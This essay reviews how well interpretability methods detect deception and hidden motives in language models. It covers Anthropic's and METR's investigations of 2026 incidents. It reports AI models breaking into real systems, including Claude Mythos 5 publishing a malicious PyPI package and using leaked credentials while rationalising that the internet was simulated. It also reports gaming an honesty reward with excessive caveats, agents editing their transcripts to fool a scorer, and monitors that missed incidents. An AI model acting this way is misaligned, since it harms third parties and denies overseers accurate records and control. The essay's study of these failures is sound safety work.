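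When models were instructed to lie, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, across 31 open models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an AUC of only 0.706 for its best probe on a role-playing test where Apollo's probe had reached 0.964 on a 70-billion-parameter model, and suggests model size as one reason for the gap. Nobody has shown that the trend extends to models trained to lie.

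### What breaks a detector

A detector can fail because the task is new or because further training has changed the model, and Cooney and colleagues found an example of each. They put the secret about the user's gender in the prompt of an unmodified Qwen model. The Apollo probe still performed at chance, so it must have failed because of the kind of lie. The "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so its weaker result on the trained models probably comes from the training.

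The researchers fitted new probes for every model they tested. Reusing an old probe adds the risk that the direction it measures has moved, as Nabi found in a small Qwen model after reinforcement learning. Training a model against a detector can also make the detector less informative.

Probes also have difficulty with longer texts. Many average their scores over the whole response, so a lie that takes up 50 tokens of a 5,000-token response accounts for only 1% of the scores averaged. Using the highest score instead avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely on long honest texts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, describes training probes on long contexts as difficult and introduces a design that classifies long prompts more accurately than averaging does. Those probes are designed to detect misuse, such as requests for help with cyberattacks.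 People can usually recognize such requests from the text, so ground truth is much easier to establish for misuse than for deception.

### Reasoning that never becomes text

A new architecture could be a bigger obstacle than further training. In latent reasoning, a model works through intermediate steps as vectors, without writing them down. Two experimental designs called Coconut and CODI take the last layer's activation and feed it back in as the next input, where an ordinary model would choose a token. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes the process in roughly this form:

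h(t) = F(prompt, e(1), …, e(t))

e(t+1) = g(h(t))

F is the transformer, h(t) is its last-layer activation after t of these steps, and e(1) to e(t) are the vectors it has received so far. The function g either leaves the activation unchanged or passes it through a small trained network. After a fixed number of steps, the model returns to writing text.

If a model could do long calculations without writing them out as tokens, a chain-of-thought monitor would have nothing to read, and researchers could no longer use the chain of thought to establish what the model believes. Probes could still use the model's activations, but the labels for training and testing them would be even harder to obtain.

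Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tried to read such vectors in GPT-2 Small and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, each with six latent steps. On logic puzzles, the models nearly always gave the same answer without the latent steps, so reading those steps would explain little. On arithmetic problems, the steps mattered. In one problem, Carmen spends 10 minutes on each of 3 crosswords and 5 minutes on each of 8 sudokus. The researchers converted the vectors into tokens with the model's output layer, much as the logit lens does, and the top tokens included 30, then 40, then the answer, 70.

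A search of the models' vectors recovered the complete expected working for up to 65% to 93% of the problems a model got right, depending on the model. The models had learned from written solutions, so it is not too surprising that their vectors followed the same steps. The search also needed the correct working in advance. A second method proposes possible steps and checks whether the readout changes as expected when the numbers in the prompt change. It found a verified line of reasoning for most right answers but only a minority of wrong ones, which an evaluator would most want explained.

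*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) notes that readings of latent reasoning usually recover only fragments, and that a decoded trace doesn't show that the answer follows from it. Its own design includes a decoder that turns the latent vectors into text, and for about half of the questions that text contained all the expected intermediate results in order. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that shifting the vectors along directions found by probes improved the reasoning in models with up to 8 billion parameters, which suggests that the models use those directions.

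All of these models are far smaller than the ones developers worry about. Forkast reports that GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, which would also move some of its reasoning out of the written text, although Astra still usually writes a chain of thought.

### How much an alarm is worth

Even a detector that transfers perfectly can produce mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 transcript in 1,000 contains deception, and that a detector catches 95% of deceptive transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. A developer runs it on 100,000 transcripts:

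- 100 are deceptive, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- 99,900 are honest, and the detector flags 999 of them.

Only 95 of the 1,094 flags, or about 9%, are correct. At a 47% detection rate, the best in Al Zami and colleagues' comparison, about 4% of flags would be correct. Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few lies. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of honest transcripts, about half of its flags would be correct.

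When only 9% of flags are correct, a single flag is far too little evidence to justify withdrawing a model. The flags can still be very useful for deciding what to read, because reviewers could find 95 of the 100 deceptive transcripts by reading about 1% of the total. Keeping only the transcripts that a second detector with the same error rates also flagged would leave about 100, 90 of them deceptive, provided the two detectors' mistakes were independent. Two probes trained on the same instructed lies would probably make many of the same mistakes.

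### How much a clean result is worth

An evaluator may also want to know whether a model has a hidden motive at all. Suppose that the evaluator's initial suspicion is 10%, and that an audit finds a hidden motive 15% of the time when there is one and never raises a false alarm. These inputs are illustrative too, although the 15% matches the best result with natural language autoencoders in Anthropic's auditing test. If the audit finds nothing, the remaining suspicion is

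(0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) ≈ 0.086

The suspicion falls only from 10% to about 8.6%. To bring it down to 1%, the audit would have to find about 91% of hidden motives.

The detection rate is the least reliable number in this calculation because researchers measure it on motives they planted themselves, and a motive that arose during ordinary training could be easier or harder to find. Cooney and colleagues consider it plausible that lie detectors can contribute to a wider audit. But they think current methods are far from being able to support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95% confidence.

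### A brain scan or another layer of evidence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues for something close to the strong hope in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wants a "brain scan" with a high probability of revealing a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, treat the problem and scan again, much as doctors use an MRI. He argues that testing behaviour isn't enough, because a deceptive model could mislead the tests and could also lie when asked about its deceit.

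Amodei's optimism came from recent progress. Researchers had found over 30 million features in one commercial model and had begun to trace how features combine into steps. In an Anthropic exercise, several teams, some with the help of interpretability tools, had found a flaw that colleagues had planted in a model. But Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, and he worried that very powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027, before interpretability methods were ready.

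Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team and is one of Smith's co-authors, took the opposite view the same year in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*. He once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but he now thinks the argument for that view holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. Its tools have errors of their own, models represent many concepts in overlapping ways, and proving that a model contains no mechanism for deception is extremely hard. When a commenter raised Apollo's probe, Nanda replied that he would be "shocked" if probes could exceed 99% confidence on unfamiliar cases in new generations of models.

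Nanda still thinks researchers should pursue interpretability, as part of a portfolio of imperfect methods in which internal evidence adds a signal whose errors differ from those of the other methods. The example with two detectors shows why this could work, and how much it depends on the errors being different. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he called himself "a big convert to probes", which he finds simple, boring and effective. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains that by December 2025 his team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards methods it can test on concrete safety tasks.

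Amodei and Nanda agree that internal evidence is useful but disagree about how reliable it can become. Amodei expects developers to combine it with other techniques. Nanda says he isn't very confident in his forecast, partly because large numbers of AIs doing research might find methods that people wouldn't.

Anthropic's goal, according to Amodei's essay, was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also bet strongly that it would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. At the end of 2026, published results are far from the 2027 goal, at least for deception and hidden motives. The best detector on Liars' Bench misses more than half of the lies at a tolerable rate of false alarms, and Anthropic's own audits with natural language autoencoders usually missed the planted motive.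 Deception may be the hardest problem to detect, so the methods could be closer to the goal on other problems, and Anthropic may have better unpublished tools. The longer-term bet is still open. Methods have improved since the essay, and researchers can now read some of the unwritten steps in a large model's reasoning.

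## Have developers and outside evaluators relied on such evidence?

Anthropic now reads its models' activations both in audits before release and in investigations after something has gone wrong. These readings can be reported at length without affecting any decision, so a useful test is whether the developer would have reached a different conclusion without them. The steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly passes this test because it gave Anthropic a reason to trust the model's perfect score on the honeypots less, though Anthropic still released the model. The most detailed account of how such evidence was used comes from 2026, after Claude models attacked real computer systems.

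### Did Claude Mythos 5 believe it was in a simulation?

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target machine. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

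In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's live database. In its chain of thought, the model kept calling the internet a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted that the model believed this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In a fuller assessment, it withdrew that description and regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

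The researchers read the chain of thought, interrupted the transcript with questions, and edited the transcript to see whether the model's next actions changed. They also read activations with natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and with a "template lens", which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word in a large body of text. These are some of the results for Mythos 5:

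| Measure | First condition | Second condition |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a piece of evidence a sign of the real internet | 79% (each piece shown alone) | 1% (during the incident) |
| Admits that it may be causing real harm | 13% (ordinary question) | 27% (question described as private) |
| Says that the target may be real, at action 67 | 11% (transcript unchanged) | 88% (added signs of a real network) |
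| Acts outside the test environment, at action 67 | about 45% (transcript unchanged) | about 45% (added signs of a real network) |
| Activations resemble those before words like "perhaps" | 8.2% of tokens (matched control) | 11.6% of tokens (sentences that call the environment simulated) |

Action 67 came just before the model committed to the PyPI plan. Signs of a real network changed what the model wrote at that step but not what it did. It abandoned uploading the package to the real PyPI only when a line in the output explicitly identified the host as live on the public internet.

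Only the last row comes from activations, and the difference there is small. The NLA results are somewhat more suggestive. The model explicitly called the environment simulated in its chain of thought at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the NLA described the environment as real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. For example, when the model wrote about a simulated Stripe checkout, the NLA described a real Stripe page as having loaded.

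Anthropic calls these readings "inconclusive on their own" and weakly suggestive. The NLA result may be even weaker than that, because the verbaliser may have supplied the key word itself, as with the chocolate-loving model. The verbaliser is a copy of Mythos 5, which calls most of the evidence real when it is given one piece out of context. Anthropic could test this by running the NLA on an exercise with an equally lifelike but simulated checkout page and counting how often the descriptions still call it real.

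The researchers also applied NLAs to answers in which Mythos 5 told them that its actions were harmless. In 103 of 2,430 answers (4%), a sign of rationalisation recurred in at least three of five NLA descriptions. One described the model as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this may only describe the text, since the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated.

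The first four rows of the table support the finding of biased reasoning without the internal evidence. The internal readings are relevant to whether the model knew its reasoning was biased, and Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. The readings supported the revised conclusion but didn't lead to it.

Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and the answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This is a little surprising, because the investigation had to correct a mistake caused by trusting the chain of thought. The best evidence for the correction came from comparing the model's behaviour under different conditions, which doesn't require honest self-reports or access to activations.

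### Cases where the readings added less

An unreleased research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, spent roughly 50,000 tokens testing whether its internet connection was real. It wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet, and it later attacked machines that it believed were other competitors' targets. In the original transcript, researchers using NLAs found a consistent sign of rationalisation at only one point and otherwise found no hidden doubts.

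The researchers then asked this model whether it would continue if it knew that its target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those it continued anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated. The NLAs showed stable rationalisation in 10 of the 210, and in none of the answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This comparison group makes the result more credible than the one for Mythos 5. But if the group consisted only of the remaining 15 answers, a 5% flag rate would still produce no flags about half the time. Confronting the model directly with the bias was much more productive, as it conceded at least part of it every time.

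Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. Anthropic's summary cites no evidence from the model's internal computations in this case. The model had written openly that the company was real, so there was no obvious hidden belief to look for.

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. New monitors that read the chain of thought after the fact missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic had made the same mistake in July. A detector that reads activations might be less easily misled, but it would have to be judged against Anthropic's live monitors, which block dangerous actions and caught these behaviours reliably.

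### What prompted the costly decisions

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several safety decisions in 2026 that led Anthropic to discard or pause work. In February, the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it was gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive caveats. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as exploitable rewards. After incidents in July, it paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

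For each of these decisions, Anthropic cites the model's behaviour, its transcripts or defects in the environments. It mentions interpretability only as one technique in the investigation then under way. The visible evidence was strong enough to act on, so reading the activations could hardly have added much.

One reason for the April freeze was Anthropic's discovery that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally trained on a model's chain of thought. Anthropic tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. The resulting errors would be hardest to find by reading the chain of thought, which could make internal evidence more important later.

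### Internal scores before a release

By November 2026, Anthropic's system cards included scores based on internal readings. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how the scores for Claude Mythos 5.2 were produced. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge then scores the evidence for a given internal state from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the state to a concrete choice. For awareness of being tested, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

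Taken literally, this result means that the model's belief that it was being tested influenced something it did in nearly half of the audit. But the judge infers this connection from readings, and only an intervention could establish it. cheema mainly complains that the card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment was at least an attempt at such an estimate.

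Awareness of being tested can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, and the 43% figure doesn't distinguish between these effects. The honeypots had probably made Sonnet 4.5 look too safe. Mythos 5, however, justified its attack on PyPI by saying that nothing around it was real. A model that reasons like this could look too dangerous in an audit because it takes more risks in a test than it would in a situation it recognised as real.

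Despite the higher score, Anthropic still rates the risk from misalignment as low. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees, though he complains that such ratings are ultimately "a function of vibes". The score gives readers a reason not to rely too heavily on the audit, but its effect on the rating is hard to see.

Anthropic has also tested its audits as a whole, using models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, published in January 2026, reports that the audits can catch a model that sabotages openly. This is an easier case than hidden sabotage, and the one where an auditor least needs the activations. The audits before Mythos 5's release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as in the PyPI incident.

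### The Risk Report and its reviewers

Anthropic's Risk Reports combine the evidence on several models into an overall judgement. The August 2026 report covers February to July. According to a blog post on its security implications, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

One of the central claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive. Anthropic gives four grounds for this:

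- Its experience with earlier models makes such misalignment unlikely.
- Experiments with deliberately adversarial training make it somewhat unlikely.
- The way it trained these particular models makes it somewhat unlikely.
- Its alignment assessment makes it unlikely.

Internal readings would normally be part of the alignment assessment, alongside behavioural tests. Anthropic therefore needs the other grounds to conclude "very unlikely" rather than "unlikely", and even much better readings would strengthen only part of the case. The report also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

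METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had raised that problem in March after reviewing an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Its main disagreement was that it thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment, which had also missed some minor misaligned behaviour that METR noticed. It recommended deeper investigation of evaluation awareness and disguised misaligned reasoning, and behavioural tests alone can't determine whether either is present.

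METR also said that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. This part of its case relied on an ordinary track record. In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems during a test, but Anthropic didn't find the transcript until August, while it was collecting material for METR. Unlike public use, the test ran with the usual safeguards switched off, and the early version may have behaved differently from the released one. But the incident still went unnoticed for months, and the strength of a clean record as evidence depends on how thoroughly someone has looked for incidents.

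In October, METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as fairly lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says they questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. The reviewers saw any evidence from model internals only as Anthropic described it, so they could judge whether its argument followed from that evidence but couldn't repeat the measurements.

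### An incident without internal evidence

The reports on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents don't mention any evidence from the models' internal computations. Henry (2026) recounts in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, working from about 1,300 transcripts and a message board that the agents had used. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers couldn't either. Henry found none of the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic" in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page report.

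The transcripts were also less reliable than usual. The agents had looked for ways to edit or delete them because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All were small, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones.

Investigators who have a model's weights can recompute its activations after an incident by running a saved transcript back through the model, even if nobody recorded them at the time. Anthropic could therefore apply NLAs to the Mythos 5 transcript afterwards. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators had no access to the main model, and altered transcripts would have produced the wrong activations wherever the text differed from what the model had originally processed. A developer who wants this option has to keep the weights and protect the logs from the model.

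Henry builds activation probes himself and argues that a sensor inside the model would have given evidence independent of what the agents wrote. That is plausible, but he also quotes a simpler explanation for the failure. OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, if it had been running. (Henry concedes that probes have weaknesses of their own. In earlier research, attackers who had access to a probe, or control over the model's training, reduced the share of cases it caught to zero.)

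### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded to the limits of these methods by deciding to measure its progress on proxy tasks, which have a measurable result and stand in for a larger goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the team's reasons for the change.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was an important reason. For much of 2024, it had judged its autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed activations from a few features, without knowing how much accuracy any practical use required. It learned more from concrete tasks. For example, it had predicted that probes built on autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this proved mostly false. The team also thought that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that now matters, which involves large models, agents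 and long chains of thought.

Nanda presents the steering of Sonnet 4.5 as a good example of the new approach, because a simple method worked better there than more complex ones. The experiment answers a specific question about one model. But Nanda's team draws a stronger conclusion from it than Anthropic did, attributing the perfect score to the model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic concluded that later training had also improved the model.

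If each method has to beat a simpler one on a task that someone has already defined, as the new strategy requires, researchers have little reason to work on understanding that might prove useful later. Auditors can't define a task in advance for finding a motive they don't suspect. In the PyPI investigation, editing the transcript explained more than the NLAs did, which favours the pragmatic approach. But no one has a simpler method for finding out whether Mythos 5 internally represented that it was on the real internet without disclosing this, and better knowledge of how models represent such a belief might be the only way.

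### Who can repeat a reading?

Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could build on its analysis. Anyone can check whether the chain of thought explains away the evidence. But recomputing the activations requires the weights, which Anthropic keeps secret, so outsiders cannot verify the 19% figure.

Outsiders can in principle repeat everything with open-weight models, but compute is a practical obstacle. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. For closed models, Henry suggests running a smaller open model on the same inputs and reading its activations. This could reveal that an input is suspicious, but the smaller model may process it quite differently, so its activations are poor evidence of why the closed model acted as it did.

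Outside evaluators usually get more access than the public but less than a full white-box evaluation needs. For its pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) lists scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview, and ten business days of access through an interface that showed the model's reasoning. Seeing the reasoning is better than seeing the summaries ordinary users get, but the list doesn't include activations.

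Evaluators can still discover serious problems this way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a case that the UK AI Security Institute found in its own tests. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute could report what the model had done, but explaining why depends much more on the developer.

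Anthropic has since given outside evaluators more access. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company hardware and office space. Separately, METR is investigating the cybersecurity incidents under an agreement that lets it see more transcripts and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. If the internal tools include those for reading activations, METR could choose its own transcripts and controls and test, for instance, how often the NLA outputs "real" in a simulated environment.

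Giving METR more access doesn't automatically let anyone else check its conclusions. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a high-access study of how much AI speeds up research at the company. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep information from competitors. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered. It also openly disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

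That arrangement could also work for internal evidence if an evaluator can rerun a reading and report whether it held up without publishing the details of the model. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Most readings of activations do too, so readers would have to trust the evaluator's judgement as well as its honesty.
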